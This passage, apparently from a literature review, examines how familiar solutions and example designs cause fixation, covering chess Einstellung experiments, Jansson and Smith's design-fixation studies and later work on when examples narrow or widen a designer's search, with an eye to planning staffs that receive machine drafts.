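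The study therefore supports the general claim that familiar material can get in the way, but not the claim that it does so by capturing the gaze. The parallel with the chess problem is also inexact, because the smothered mate is a slow but valid solution, while CUT does not meet the puzzle's requirements at all. Students had no adequate solution to settle for, which may be why the interference was small.

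Radiology offers a closer parallel to an adequate solution that ends the search. Experts who find one abnormality on an X-ray tend to miss others. Researchers call this error satisfaction of search. Sheridan and Reingold think the first abnormality might draw attention to similar features, but they describe the cause as controversial. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet suggest that the mechanism they found in chess also contributes to biases as different as confirmation bias and scientists' neglect of inconvenient results, but their chess experiments did not test this.

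### Whether expertise makes people rigid

Bilalić and colleagues object that studies used to show that expertise makes people inflexible take people outside their field. On that long-standing view, practice makes responses fast and automatic, and therefore hard to stop. In one study, experienced bridge players had more trouble than novices when researchers changed the deeper rules of the game, but Bilalić and colleagues consider bridge with new rules a new game. In another, people who knew a lot about baseball did worse on word puzzles designed to make them think of baseball, but knowing baseball does not make someone an expert at word puzzles.

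The opposing view is that experts are more likely to think of a rare solution, because they have stored a great many patterns and can distinguish finely between them. Luchins's participants had learned only one formula for the jar problems, whereas a grandmaster knows the smothered mate and a very large number of alternatives.

The chess results favour this second view, at least on who finds the better move. Each drop of 100 rating points cut the odds of finding the short mate by a factor of 3.67 in the first experiment and 1.82 in the second. Knowing less did not appear to help, since the players below Candidate Master level who tried the two-solution position in the first experiment all missed the short mate.

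Stronger players were more likely to think of the best move straight away. On the four harder positions, grandmasters and International Masters did so in half of the cases, compared with only 9 percent for Candidate Masters. Stronger players were also better at recovering when something else came to mind first. On the three positions where some players saw the best move immediately, players who missed it at first found it later in 11 of 12 cases among the strongest group, 13 of 24 among Masters and 11 of 32 among Candidate Masters.

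Still, grandmasters can get stuck too. All six found the short mate in the first experiment, but under the statistical model that Bilalić and colleagues fitted to their data, an average grandmaster had only a 64 percent chance of finding it. If that is right, all six would succeed about 7 percent of the time. Bilalić and McLeod write that even grandmasters failed when the researchers made the situation tricky enough. In the second experiment, every Candidate Master solved the easiest position with the familiar move still available, while fewer than half of the Class C players did. Whether a player gets stuck seems to depend on how hard the better move is for that player to find.

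The size of the impairment suggests the same thing. If expertise weakened the effect itself, the impairment should shrink as skill rises, but it was about three standard deviations for International Masters, Masters and Candidate Masters in both experiments. The grandmasters' results also fit this pattern, since players three standard deviations below them would fall between Class A, where 63 percent found the short mate without the distraction, and Candidate Master, where everyone did. A familiar solution may therefore make the better one harder to find by roughly the same amount for everyone, and the strongest players may succeed because they have more skill than the problem requires. The groups are too small to establish this, but it explains the data at least as well as Bilalić and colleagues' conclusion that experts become less prone to the effect as they improve. It would also mean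 that seniority protects a planner only on problems well within that planner's ability.

Their third experiment shows that players can also get stuck by rejecting the right idea. Twelve specialists in one line of play saw three related positions. A standard plan worked in the first but failed in the second because a bishop stood on a different square. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but a knight had also moved and the plan worked again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the seven other players did. Most of those seven had thought of the plan but dismissed it, because the reason for rejecting it, which had been sound in the second position, still seemed to apply.

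The harm in staying with a first idea also depends on how good first ideas tend to be. In a 2022 study by Medvegy and colleagues, which included grandmasters, the first move players thought of was usually better than the second, and the second better than the third. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the study with 92 mostly weaker players. They gave players 15 seconds to name a move, 45 seconds to list others and four minutes to make a final choice. This time the first move was not reliably better than the later ones, and players kept it as their final choice in 37 percent of cases. None of the four positions contained a planted familiar solution, so the study does not measure the Einstellung effect, but it suggests that strong players have more reason to trust their first idea than weaker players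 do.

There is less evidence on experts outside games. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study of experienced bushfire fighters, whose forecasts of a fire's path reversed when researchers presented the same problem in a different context. The one senior expert in the study coped with the contradiction. That fits the chess results, in which fixation weakened as skill rose, but it is evidence from only one person.

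In all the chess experiments, the first idea came from the player's own memory, prompted by the board. People can also be hindered by material that someone else supplies. Bilalić and colleagues describe a 1968 memory experiment in which people tried to name as many American states as they could. Those who received some names as examples recalled fewer than those who received none.

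## How an example solution narrows later designs

In 1991 David Jansson and the psychologist Steven Smith found that showing examples to engineering students and working engineers narrowed the designs that followed, an effect they called design fixation. Examples might have helped more than they hindered, because designers have to invent something, whereas people recalling the American states only have to remember names. Crilly and Cardoso (2017), in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, quote Jansson and Smith's definition of fixation as a "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits the output of early design work. Crilly and Cardoso prefer a definition that leaves open whether the effect does harm, since designers often have good reason to reuse what already works. Jansson and Smith avoided this ambiguity by using examples with faults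 in them.

### Three design problems with a sample drawing

In each experiment, students received a written design problem and had to produce several designs. Half of them, the fixation group, also saw a drawing of a sample design before they began, while the control group saw only the problem.

One problem was a car-mounted bicycle rack. The brief, reproduced in cmudrc's *Car-Mounted Bicycle Rack*, called for a rack that is easy to attach, easy to load, harmless to bike and car, and suitable for all makes of both. Two others were a measuring cup for blind people and a cheap, disposable coffee cup that does not spill. An anonymous online outline of the paper, 导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023), lists 16 students in the fixation group for the measuring cup and 15 in the control group.

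Smith later wrote in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas* that the two groups produced equal numbers of designs in every experiment, but the fixation group's designs were far more likely to contain features of the sample, including its faults. Smith gives no percentages, so the account shows the direction of the effect but not its size. A further experiment also scored the designs for creativity, and the fixation group scored lower.

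The straw in the sample coffee cup shows how a fault in an example could spread to later designs. A straw is attractive because it lets someone drink without taking the lid off, but the one in the drawing leaked, so the cup failed the one requirement that set it apart from an ordinary cup. The instructions pointed this out and told students not to use straws or mouthpieces, but students who had seen the drawing still put them in their own cups. According to the outline, Jansson and Smith separately counted designs with straws, designs with mouthpieces and designs that would leak. Separate counts are useful because a student could keep the straw and fix the leak, for instance by adding a valve.

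The sample measuring cup lacked an overflow device, which the design needed, presumably because a blind cook cannot see when the cup is too full. Students who saw the sample tended to leave the device out as well. It seems likely that they took their idea of what a measuring cup consists of from the sample, since they could not have been copying a part that appealed to them. Omissions like this are harder to warn people about, because whoever writes the warning must first notice what is missing.

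Jansson and Smith also found fixation in professional engineers. The outline lists 13 volunteers from the structural design department of a large company in Fort Worth, Texas. If they were split evenly, each group had six or seven people, and one or two of them could have changed the result considerably. The experiment makes it unlikely that only students fixate, but it is too small to show whether professionals are more or less prone to fixation than students.

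### How the measures can disagree

Researchers cannot observe fixation directly. *The trade-off between design fixation and quality* notes that they usually judge it by how far people's designs copy the example. Four measures are common:

- Feature copying is the reappearance of the example's features in later designs. Researchers count the features, or the share of designs that contain them.
- Fluency is the number of ideas a person produces.
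- Variety is the number of different kinds of idea. To count kinds, researchers usually break the problem into functions, such as holding water and releasing it, and list the principles each design uses.
- Novelty is how unusual an idea is. One way to score it is 1 minus the share of designs in a comparison pool that use the same principle. Other researchers ask a panel of experts to rate it.

The results depend heavily on the choice of measure, as an invented case shows. Suppose people who saw no example design 100 coffee cups, of which 50 have a valve in the lid, 30 a weighted base, 10 a screw cap, 5 a straw and 5 a gel that soaks up spills. A valve then scores 0.5 for novelty, a weighted base 0.7, a screw cap 0.9, and a straw or a gel 0.95.

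Three other designers work on the problem. Designer A has seen the sample with the straw and draws five cups with straws and one with a valve. Designer B has seen no sample and draws two cups with valves, one with a weighted base and one with a screw cap. Designer C has seen the sample and draws four cups, one each with a straw, a gel, a screw cap and a weighted base.

| Measure | Designer A (saw sample) | Designer B (no sample) | Designer C (saw sample) |
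|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Fluency, leaving out straws | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Variety | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Share of designs with a straw | 83% | 0% | 25% |
| Average novelty | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

Designer A is the most fixated but has the highest fluency and ties for the highest novelty. The novelty score is misleading because straws are rare in designs by people who never saw the example, so a copied straw counts as an unusual idea. Designer C copied something but explored more widely than Designer B, who copied nothing. Designer A falls from first place to last if the researchers leave out designs that repeat the example.

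In the 1991 experiments, students who saw an example produced as many designs as those who did not, but copied more of its features. This does not by itself show that they considered fewer kinds of solution, because a student can copy one part of an example and vary everything else. Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, criticise studies of examples for relying on a simple count of designs, which does not measure variety. They expect that a suitable measure would have shown less variety in those studies too, but this is a guess, because nobody had scored the data that way.

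### Where the effect failed to appear

Purcell, Williams and colleagues (1993) report in *Fixation Effects* that early attempts to repeat the 1991 result were largely unsuccessful, and that some of what looked like fixation was closely related to familiarity with existing products. For example, someone who has often seen bicycle racks may draw a familiar one whether or not they are shown a sample. The participants also differed from Jansson and Smith's in experience and discipline.

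Purcell and colleagues therefore chose an original problem whose familiarity to the designers they could control. They recruited designers of the same discipline and level of experience as in 1991, along with designers from other disciplines, and added a second sample drawing. They found clear fixation when both the discipline and the drawing matched the original experiment. The original drawing did not affect designers from other disciplines, and the new drawing affected nobody.

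Purcell and colleagues suggest that an example fixates designers when it relies on principles from their own discipline. *Design and other types of fixation* (Purcell and Gero, 1996) reviewed this series of experiments. As later researchers summarise it, mechanical engineers became fixated and industrial designers did not. The explanation fits these results, but two drawings are too few to test it, since they could have differed in many ways besides the principles they used. However, *Give design a break* describes an experiment in which industrial design students did become fixated on a solution, whether they saw a picture of it or read a description.

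If an example has to match a designer's expertise, people without design training should hardly be affected. Chrysikou and Weisberg (2003), in *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving*, tested this with 89 undergraduates at Temple University, using the bicycle rack and the coffee cup. One group received the standard problem. Another also received a faulty example with a description of its parts, and a third received the example with instructions to avoid its faults. The students worked alone and thought aloud. The researchers then scored each design on five measures:

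- how closely it resembled the example physically,
- whether it reproduced parts of the example,
- whether it was analogous to the example,
- whether it contained the flaws the experimenter had pointed out,
- whether it contained other flaws that participants had discovered.

Across the five measures, students who saw the example without the instructions showed significantly more fixation than the control group. The instructions removed the effect, contrary to what Jansson and Smith had found. Chrysikou and Weisberg's *Following the wrong footsteps* reached similar conclusions from 176 recordings of people thinking aloud, and again with 60 people who worked silently, so thinking aloud had not caused the fixation.

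Fixation therefore does not require expertise that matches the example. Perttula and Liikkanen point out that the two groups may have copied different things. Chrysikou and Weisberg's students reproduced physical features of the drawing, while Purcell's designers mostly reproduced its underlying principles. An industrial designer who sees an unfamiliar mechanism may fall back on the methods of the trade, whereas a student without such methods has little but the drawing to start from. This would reconcile the findings, though no experiment seems to have compared the two groups using the same drawing and scoring.

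People within a group also differ in whether they copy an example. Downie, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Fixation to Pictorial Examples in Design Problem Solving*, examined whether habits of learning, perception and cognitive control help explain who copies. Preliminary analyses suggest that these habits account for part of the effect.

### Fixation among people who teach design

In *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design* (2010), Linsey, Tseng and colleagues reported an experiment on 31 people at a workshop on innovation in engineering. Most of the 31 were university staff who taught or studied design, and almost two thirds of those at the workshop had worked in industry for at least a year. Design researchers might be expected to resist an example better than most people, because many have taught students about the pitfalls of generating ideas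 and some have read the studies on fixation.

Participants had 45 minutes to design a machine that shells peanuts quickly, without mains electricity, in places such as Haiti and West Africa. There was a prize for the most solutions. Nine people saw only the problem, and twelve also saw an example, a petrol-driven press that crushes the shells. The other ten saw the example along with analogies, a list of energy sources and other aids meant to counteract its influence. The press was complex, expensive to make and likely to damage the nuts. Linsey and colleagues say these faults should have been obvious to all the participants.

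The twelve who saw only the example produced fewer ideas than the control group, a difference that would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time if the example had no effect. They used a larger share of the example's eight features, and a larger share of their machines ran on petrol. The petrol engine was comparable to the leaky straw, because it was a poor choice for the setting and the control group used it only occasionally.

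The evidence that the experts explored fewer kinds of solution is weaker. As their closest measure of variety, Linsey and colleagues counted how many of 16 types of energy source, such as wind, animals and human effort, each person used. They conclude that the fixation group used fewer types than the control group, but that difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the overall difference among the three groups (p = 0.19). Groups of 9 to 12 people may have been too small to detect a real difference.

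The experts knew the example had influenced them, but misjudged how. Those who saw only the example tended to think its influence had been positive. If designers said in a survey that an example had helped them, their answers would therefore be weak evidence that it had.

Viswanathan and Linsey (2011), in *Understanding Fixation*, gave the same problem to 19 final-year engineering students and compared them with the experts. The experts produced more ideas in every condition. Even experts who had seen the example produced more ideas than students who had not, so the example reduced the experts' lead but did not eliminate it. Viswanathan and Linsey also conclude that experts fixate more than novices, because the example changed the experts' designs but had little effect on the students'.

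The study supports the claim that knowing about design does not prevent fixation, but not the claim that such knowledge makes fixation worse. Students in the control group used most of the example's features without having seen it, so a comparison with them could detect little copying. The groups had only six or seven students each, and nobody offered them a prize. Different raters had also scored the two samples, and when Viswanathan and Linsey checked the raters against each other, the raters' counts of copied features differed by 55 percent.

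### Memory, sampling and sunk cost

Smith explains fixation as a failure of memory. A design problem can call up many competing ideas. A recently seen example has an advantage that grows each time it comes to mind, making other ideas harder to recall. Smith compares this with word puzzles. People who had just read ANALOGY had great difficulty completing a fragment of ALLERGY because the similar word kept coming to mind. Telling them not to think about the earlier words did not help.

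On this account, people who see an example should use its features more often than people who don't, even when trying to avoid them. Smith, Ward and Schumacher found this in 1993 when they asked people to invent toys. Half of the participants first saw three example toys, all of which were electronic, used a ball and involved a lot of physical activity. They invented as many toys as the control group, but their toys were far more likely to have those three features. This happened even when the researchers asked for toys as different from the examples as possible, so the participants were probably not copying the examples just because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

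Perttula and Liikkanen doubt that a drawing someone has just seen is necessarily easier to recall than the familiar products that person already knows, since researchers choose the examples more or less arbitrarily. They think it more likely that an example affects how the designer understands the problem, much as practice did in the jar experiments. Their main alternative explanation, however, does not require a mental block.

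The sampling probability effect can lower the scores of people who have seen an example, even if their thinking has not changed. People asked for ideas usually produce the common ones first and the unusual ones later. If the example already contains some of the common ideas, people who have seen it can no longer contribute them as their own, so they score lower than the control group.

Perttula and Liikkanen gave 16 mechanical engineering students 20 minutes to design a device that waters house plants while the owner is away. Eight of the students saw four quite different examples: a stand with hanging bags of water that someone punctures when the plant needs watering, an ice cube that melts in a temperature-controlled bag, a pot with a built-in water container, and an electric pump on a timer. The researchers told the students not to copy them.

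| Average per student | Saw four examples | Saw no example |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| Categories of solution | 12.9 | 13.0 |
| Categories not already in the examples | 6.0 | 13.0 |

The students who saw examples did not use the examples' principles significantly more often than the control group did, but they covered less than half as many new categories. Perttula and Liikkanen attribute this difference to sampling.

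Much of that difference comes from how they scored the designs. They removed the examples' categories from the total for students who had seen the examples, but not from the control group's total of 13.0. The control group used those categories about as often, so removing them from both totals would have made the gap much smaller and might have closed it. The result shows that an idea is not new to someone who has already seen it, but not that these students explored less. The examples covered about a dozen categories, so someone choosing from those and a student's six new ones would have had more kinds of solution to choose from than a typical control student produced.

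The counting method could explain part of the drop in ideas that Linsey and colleagues reported. They counted only non-redundant ideas, a measure that Viswanathan and Linsey describe as leaving out ideas that reuse parts of the example. People who copy more therefore have more ideas excluded from their total. The lower count partly measures copying, so it is not independent evidence that the example made people less productive.

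Sampling cannot explain why the fixation group copied more than the control group. If the example only removed common ideas from the pool, the fixation group would not have drawn more straws and petrol engines than people who saw no example. Some process must bring the example's features into later designs, whether competition in memory or a changed understanding of the problem. The plant-watering study found no increase in copying, but with eight students per group it could easily have missed a moderate one. It also used four varied examples instead of one, and earlier experiments suggest that this difference matters.

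Some copying may be deliberate. Perttula and Liikkanen recorded the students thinking aloud, and well over half of the ideas in both groups openly built on an earlier idea. A designer who keeps a pump that works and redesigns the water tank is making progress, but someone counting copied features would take the pump as a sign of fixation. The examples also prompted new ideas. Students referred to an example just before adding a new kind of solution in 13 cases, about a quarter of the new solutions in that group. Deliberate reuse doesn't explain the forbidden straws well, however, because the students had been told that straws leaked.

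Another explanation is sunk cost, the tendency to keep something because of the effort already put into it. Hallihan, Cheong and Shu (2012) cite Viswanathan and Linsey's argument that it contributes to fixation when designers build physical prototypes, but note that this covers only one kind of design task. Sunk cost cannot explain the basic effect of an example, since Jansson and Smith's students had put no work into the drawing they copied. But it may explain why designers hold on to their own early ideas, or to an example they have spent hours improving.

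A break from the problem could help show whether people copy an example because it is fresh in memory or because of sunk cost, the effort they have already put into it. If memory is the cause, copying should fade after a break, but a break does not reduce the effort already spent. In a 1989 study of picture puzzles, Smith and Blankenship found that misleading clues did less harm when more time passed between attempts. None of the experiments described here varied both the effort people put into an example and the length of a break. The evidence therefore favours memory as the explanation when people have just been handed an example, but the question remains open when they have worked on it.

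### Whether fewer ideas means less imagination

People who see an example may produce fewer ideas because they spend longer recording each one, rather than because they have trouble thinking of them. Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues (2017), in *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments*, suggest that people take the example, usually a careful drawing with notes, as a guide to how much detail they should provide. The control group has no such guide and may write down an idea in a few words. A sketch with notes takes longer than a short phrase, so the control group records more ideas in the same amount of time.

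Vasconcelos and colleagues looked for this pattern in data from three earlier experiments. In one, researchers gave 55 first-year engineering students at Cambridge ten minutes to think of ways people could avoid buying larger bicycles as they grow, and asked them to sketch and write down their ideas. One group of 27 students also saw a sketch of a modular bicycle with interchangeable parts, which the researchers introduced as an example of how to present ideas. Two raters scored each idea for elaboration from 1 to 5. An idea scored 1 if it had only a little text or a rough sketch, and 5 if its text and sketch were both at least as detailed as the example's.

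In two of the three experiments, people who had seen no example produced more ideas overall and more text-only ideas, while people who had seen one developed their ideas further. The third experiment did not show this pattern. The criticism therefore has some support, but it may not apply to every study.

The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people who spend longer on each idea will produce fewer, but people who run out of ideas also have more time to spend on each. A better test would show the control group an equally detailed drawing of an unrelated product, so that both groups knew what level of detail to aim for. If the gap in fluency then disappeared, elaboration would be the better explanation.

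Elaboration may explain why Linsey's experts produced fewer ideas, but it does not explain why their machines ran on petrol. It also does not affect the original 1991 result, in which both groups produced the same number of designs but differed in what they copied. The evidence that examples lead designers to copy features is therefore stronger than the evidence that examples reduce the number of ideas. Variety is the closest measure of a narrowed search, but these studies measured it least often and with the least clear results.

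Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly point out in *Computer-based ‘mental set’ tasks* that when a design task is open-ended, researchers often cannot tell whether designers overlooked a kind of solution or considered and rejected it. They instead used a computer game structured like Luchins's jar problems, in which engineers built bridges strong enough to carry a train and tried to keep the cost down. In five rounds, a bridge would stand only if it used every available anchor point. Four other rounds could be solved that way or more cheaply with fewer anchor points, and in one round using every anchor point always went over budget.

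The game's software recorded every change and calculated the cost, so nobody had to judge how creative a bridge was. In an analysis of 36 engineers, those who developed a mental set failed to find the cheaper bridges that others found, and worked less efficiently. The first finding is nearly true by definition, because researchers recognise a mental set by the failure to find a better method. The game still shows that fixation can occur in a design task that has an objectively better answer. But the engineers arrived at the familiar approach themselves, so the game tests the effect of a practised method, not of a finished solution supplied by someone else.

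## Which examples narrow designs and which widen them

Most experiments on example solutions are small, and few measure variety well. One remedy is to pool them, as Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan did with 43 design studies in *Fixation or inspiration?* (2015). People who saw examples produced more ideas related to them, and their ideas fell into fewer categories. But their ideas were more novel, and the more they copied, the better their solutions tended to be.

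These findings are compatible because variety and novelty measure different things. In the invented coffee-cup case from the previous section, a valve scored 0.5 for novelty, a weighted base 0.7, a screw cap 0.9 and an absorbent gel 0.95. A designer who has seen no example draws the first three, which makes three kinds of idea with an average novelty of 0.7. Another designer, who has seen the gel, draws four cups that use it in different ways. These count as only one kind of idea, but its novelty is 0.95, and the fourth cup may work better than the first. Sio and colleagues similarly suggest that a single uncommon example may lead people to search one remote part of the problem in depth instead of moving between different parts.

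Much of the novelty may instead come from the example. The second designer did not think of the gel and would have scored 0.95 just by redrawing it. This would also help explain why Sio and colleagues found larger gains in novelty when the examples were less common. The link between copying and quality is ambiguous too, since it presumably depends on what people copy. Copying a good mechanism improves a design, but the leaky straw made a cup worse.

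Still, copying from examples does not always reduce original ideas. *Early and Repeated Exposure to Examples Improves Creative Work* (Kulkarni, Dow and Klemmer, 2012) describes a 1996 experiment in which Marsh and colleagues asked people to draw creatures from an alien planet. The examples all had four legs, antennae and a tail, and people who saw them used those features more often than people who had not. But both groups used unusual features, such as tentacles or propellers, equally often. The copied features had replaced common ones, such as noses and mouths.

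### Common and uncommon examples

Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Examples facilitate divergent thinking*, varied how common the examples were and when participants saw them in two online experiments, with 205 and 207 participants. In the first, people had five minutes to suggest ways of dealing with Pat, a classmate whose chatter keeps them from working. In the second, they had five minutes to list uses for a newspaper. Most participants saw two examples for one minute, either at the start or in the fourth minute. For the classroom problem, the common examples were talking with Pat and punching him, and one of the novel examples was pretending to have a toothache and be unable to speak.

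| Average per person | No examples | Common, early | Novel, early | Common, late | Novel, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom: ideas | 2.98 | 2.20 | 3.09 | 3.98 | 4.11 |
| Classroom: kinds of idea | 1.71 | 1.53 | 1.82 | 3.17 | 3.34 |
| Classroom: originality (1–5) | 1.98 | 1.88 | 2.41 | 1.87 | 2.29 |
| Newspaper: ideas | 4.23 | 5.63 | 4.73 | 6.73 | 7.95 |
| Newspaper: kinds of idea | 2.38 | 3.05 | 2.73 | 4.52 | 5.05 |
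| Newspaper: originality (1–5) | 2.02 | 2.15 | 2.27 | 2.15 | 2.41 |

Novel examples led to more original ideas than common ones in both experiments, while common examples left originality close to the control group's. Some of the gain from novel examples may come from people repeating them. The scoring rules excluded redundant ideas but did not specify how to treat ideas taken from the examples, so someone who copied the toothache example may have received credit for it.

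Common examples do not always reduce the number of ideas people produce. People who saw them at the start of the classroom problem produced fewer ideas than the control group, but those who saw them at the start of the newspaper task produced more.

Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, classify examples by whether they change the designer's idea of the object. A restrictive example leaves the object's definition and attributes unchanged, while an expansive example adds an unexpected attribute that changes what the object is. For the coffee cup, a tighter lid would be restrictive, and a cup that sets the coffee into a jelly until someone wants to drink it would be expansive. In two studies, people who saw a restrictive example proposed less original solutions than people who saw an expansive one.

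Whether an example keeps the usual definition of the problem is a different property from how common it is, although the two often go together. A lid with a very rare kind of valve is still a lid on a cup. If Agogué and colleagues are right, an unusual example may do little to widen a search when it keeps the usual definition. Their result only ranks the two kinds of example against each other, and does not establish that an expansive example is better than none. The classification also depends on someone's judgement of what is unexpected, which probably varies with the designer's experience.

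### How many examples, and how detailed

In the pooled studies, examples improved novelty and quality more when people saw fewer of them, and a single uncommon example helped most. This evidence is weaker than it may seem because it compares different experiments, which may also have differed in their tasks, time limits or participants. The classic fixation experiments also used a single example, so showing fewer examples does not prevent fixation if those examples are ordinary or faulty.

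The number of examples also matters less than how much they differ. Three example aliens that all have four legs, antennae and a tail are in effect one example shown three times, at least for those features. Four plant-watering devices that work on different principles span a much wider range of designs. An experiment that varies the number of examples without controlling their similarity therefore provides little evidence about a staff that receives several machine drafts.

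Some evidence suggests that the detail in an example affects what people copy. According to *The trade-off between design fixation and quality*, computer-aided design models led designers to identify and copy an example's key effective features, whereas photographs and sketches gave them less visual information. With more detail, designers may therefore copy more, including more of the features that work. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a careful drawing can also slow people down by encouraging them to present their own ideas with equal care.

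Replacing the picture with words does not reliably help. *Inspiration for styling tasks* (Wu, van den Hende and colleagues, 2024) reviews research suggesting that words leave designers more room for interpretation, while pictures of closely related solutions can make them too attached to particular features. But in the largest experiment described below, the examples had the same effects on novelty whether students saw a picture or a text.

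Completeness is harder to assess because it is not the same as detail. Even a rough sketch can show a whole solution. Studies comparing sketches, photographs and computer models vary how much of a design people can see, but they do not test whether half a solution narrows the search less than a whole one. This is a serious gap for research on machine drafts, because completeness is their most distinctive feature.

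### Near and far examples

An example is near if it comes from the same field as the problem or shares many surface features with it, and far if it does not. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with products for eating in cars, for which a cup holder is a near example and a dentist's lamp is a far one.

Chan, Fu and colleagues tested the distance, commonness and format of examples together in *On the Benefits and Pitfalls of Analogies for Innovative Design* (2011). They asked 153 students, mostly in mechanical engineering, to design a cheap, portable device that collects energy from human motion for use in poor rural areas. The students first worked for ten minutes without examples. Most then spent ten minutes reviewing two patents and noting any ideas they prompted, while a control group of 24 kept generating ideas. Everyone then worked for another ten minutes.

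The near patents were for devices that generate electricity, such as a waterwheel generator (common) or a machine that draws power from ocean waves (uncommon). The far patents had other purposes; the common ones included a pendulum clock mechanism, and the uncommon ones were an accelerometer and a floor that isolates a building's contents from earthquakes.

Far patents led to more novel ideas than near ones, and uncommon patents to more novel ideas than common ones. Students who saw far, uncommon patents also produced more novel ideas than the control group. Far and uncommon patents also increased the variation in quality, which helps a team that needs one excellent idea and can discard the rest, but hurts a team that has no time to sort good ideas from bad.

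Each combination of distance and commonness used only two patents, so the result for far, uncommon examples comes from just an accelerometer and an earthquake floor. Other patents might have done better or worse. The students also saw the patents only after a first attempt, so the experiment does not show what effect the same patents would have had at the start.

Other research on distance is less consistent. Wu and colleagues note that a very distant example may take so much effort to interpret that it hinders people. In their study, designers had to give a product an appearance that expressed an intended meaning. Those who saw near examples that conveyed the meaning expressed it better than those who saw none, and their designs were about as original. A near example may therefore do little harm when the task is to fit an established character, but more when the task is to find a new mechanism.

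### Before work starts or after a first attempt

The staff receives a machine draft before developing any COAs of its own, so experiments that vary when people see an example are the most relevant, but their results conflict.

Kulkarni and colleagues adapted the alien task for 81 people recruited online, who drew as many creatures as they could in two seven-minute sessions. Before each session they spent 90 seconds either looking at three examples, which they were told not to copy, or thinking about what to draw. Other online workers listed each drawing's features and rated its creativity without knowing which group it came from.

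| Average | No examples | Before first session | Before second session | Before both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied features per drawing | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Uncommon features per drawing | 0.95 | 1.15 | 0.78 | 1.21 |
| Creativity rating (1–7) | 3.71 | 4.10 | 3.43 | 4.22 |
| Drawings per session | 4.00 | 3.00 | 3.68 | 3.00 |

Early examples increased copying but also raised creativity ratings, and seeing the same examples twice produced the highest ratings. Examples shown only before the second session did not help. Kulkarni and colleagues had expected late examples to give the same creative benefit with less copying. They suggest that early examples show people the range of acceptable answers, and that people who already have their own idea find it harder to take anything but the most obvious features from an example.

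The comparison would understate any benefit from late examples, because the averages cover both sessions and late examples could affect only the second. That cannot fully explain the difference between early and late examples, because the late group's ratings were below the control group's. The increase in uncommon features with early examples narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so the case for early exposure rests mainly on the ratings.

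Yuan and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In both of their experiments, people who saw examples in the fourth minute produced more ideas, and far more kinds of idea, than people who saw them at the start. Timing did not significantly affect originality.

Part of this advantage may come from repeating the examples. In the classroom problem, the late groups produced about 1.5 more kinds of idea than the control group, and two examples could have supplied all of them. But it is unclear why people would repeat examples they saw late and not examples they saw early. In the newspaper task, the late groups gained 2.1 to 2.7 kinds, slightly more than repetition alone could explain.

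The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest because they measured different benefits. Kulkarni and colleagues assessed how creative each drawing was but did not count the kinds of creature drawn. Yuan and colleagues found that late examples had an advantage in the number and variety of ideas, but not in their originality. Early examples may help people develop an idea, while late examples may help them find another after their own have run out.

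The right moment to see examples may also differ from person to person. Siangliulue, Chan and colleagues tested this in *Providing Timely Examples Improves the Quantity and Quality of Generated Ideas* (2015). People had 15 minutes to think of products that use a fabric that can display images and video. One group could request examples, another received them after 30 seconds without typing, a third received them at the start and every three minutes thereafter, and a fourth saw none.

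People who received examples when idle produced the most ideas, an average of 13.8, compared with 8.8 for those who received them on a schedule and 10.9 for the control group. Siangliulue and colleagues conclude that badly timed examples can be worse than none, but the difference between the scheduled and control groups was not statistically significant. The ideas of people who requested examples were rated the most novel, about a third of a standard deviation above the control group's. In the cases the researchers examined, 84 percent of the ideas that followed requested examples borrowed something from them, compared with 53 percent when the examples appeared automatically.

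This suggests that copying does less harm when people are looking for something to use. However, the researchers excluded 7 of the 26 people in the request group because they had asked for examples once or not at all. The remaining 19 may have been more engaged than the people in the other groups, which would raise their scores regardless of when they saw the examples.

An example's distance from the problem may also determine when it has an effect. *Overcoming Blocks in Conceptual Design* reports an experiment in which information very similar to the problem affected people's solutions even when they saw it before starting work. Distant information had an effect only when they saw it during a break after they had started. One explanation is that an unsolved problem stays active in memory, so people notice connections they would otherwise miss. If so, a staff that has not yet worked on a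 problem can be influenced by a conventional plan but is unlikely to get much from an unusual analogy.

Some evidence from industry suggests that examples introduced later can help. *Creative stimulation in conceptual design* (2008) analysed case studies of idea generation in companies. After the first 20 minutes, teams produced markedly fewer ideas that ended up in the concepts presented at the next project review, but useful ideas became more frequent when the teams received new stimuli. Case studies cannot show, however, whether the same teams would have done as well or better with those stimuli from the start.

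The conditions most like an unrequested early draft are Kulkarni's early examples, Yuan's early common examples and Siangliulue's scheduled examples. Output fell clearly in the alien task and the classroom problem, rose in the newspaper task, and did not change reliably in the fabric task. Only Yuan and colleagues counted kinds of idea, and they found no significant reduction. The pooled studies show that examples reduce variety in general, but these four experiments do not establish that an early example reduces it compared with no example.

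Conflicts like this are common in the field. Vasconcelos and Crilly (2016), in *Inspiration and fixation*, reviewed 25 studies that all used a similar experimental approach, and found great variety in both methods and results. The studies manipulated 14 variables in total, which would average fewer than two studies per variable if each study had tested only one. Some tested several, but there are still few direct repetitions.

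Combining the best result for each property into a recipe is therefore risky. A finding about two patents after ten minutes of engineering work may not hold for two uses of a newspaper after three minutes of typing. The finding that people copy examples has held up in many settings. The evidence on when to show an example is much less secure, and a number such as Yuan's gain of 1.5 kinds of idea probably applies only to tasks very like the original.

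### Open and blind design contests

In online design contests, people work for a prize and the examples come from competitors. In an open contest, designers can see the other entries. In a blind contest on the platform 99designs, they can see only their own designs and the client's star ratings of the other entries, according to 99designs' *What is a blind contest?*. They can therefore learn that a rival has a good idea without seeing it.

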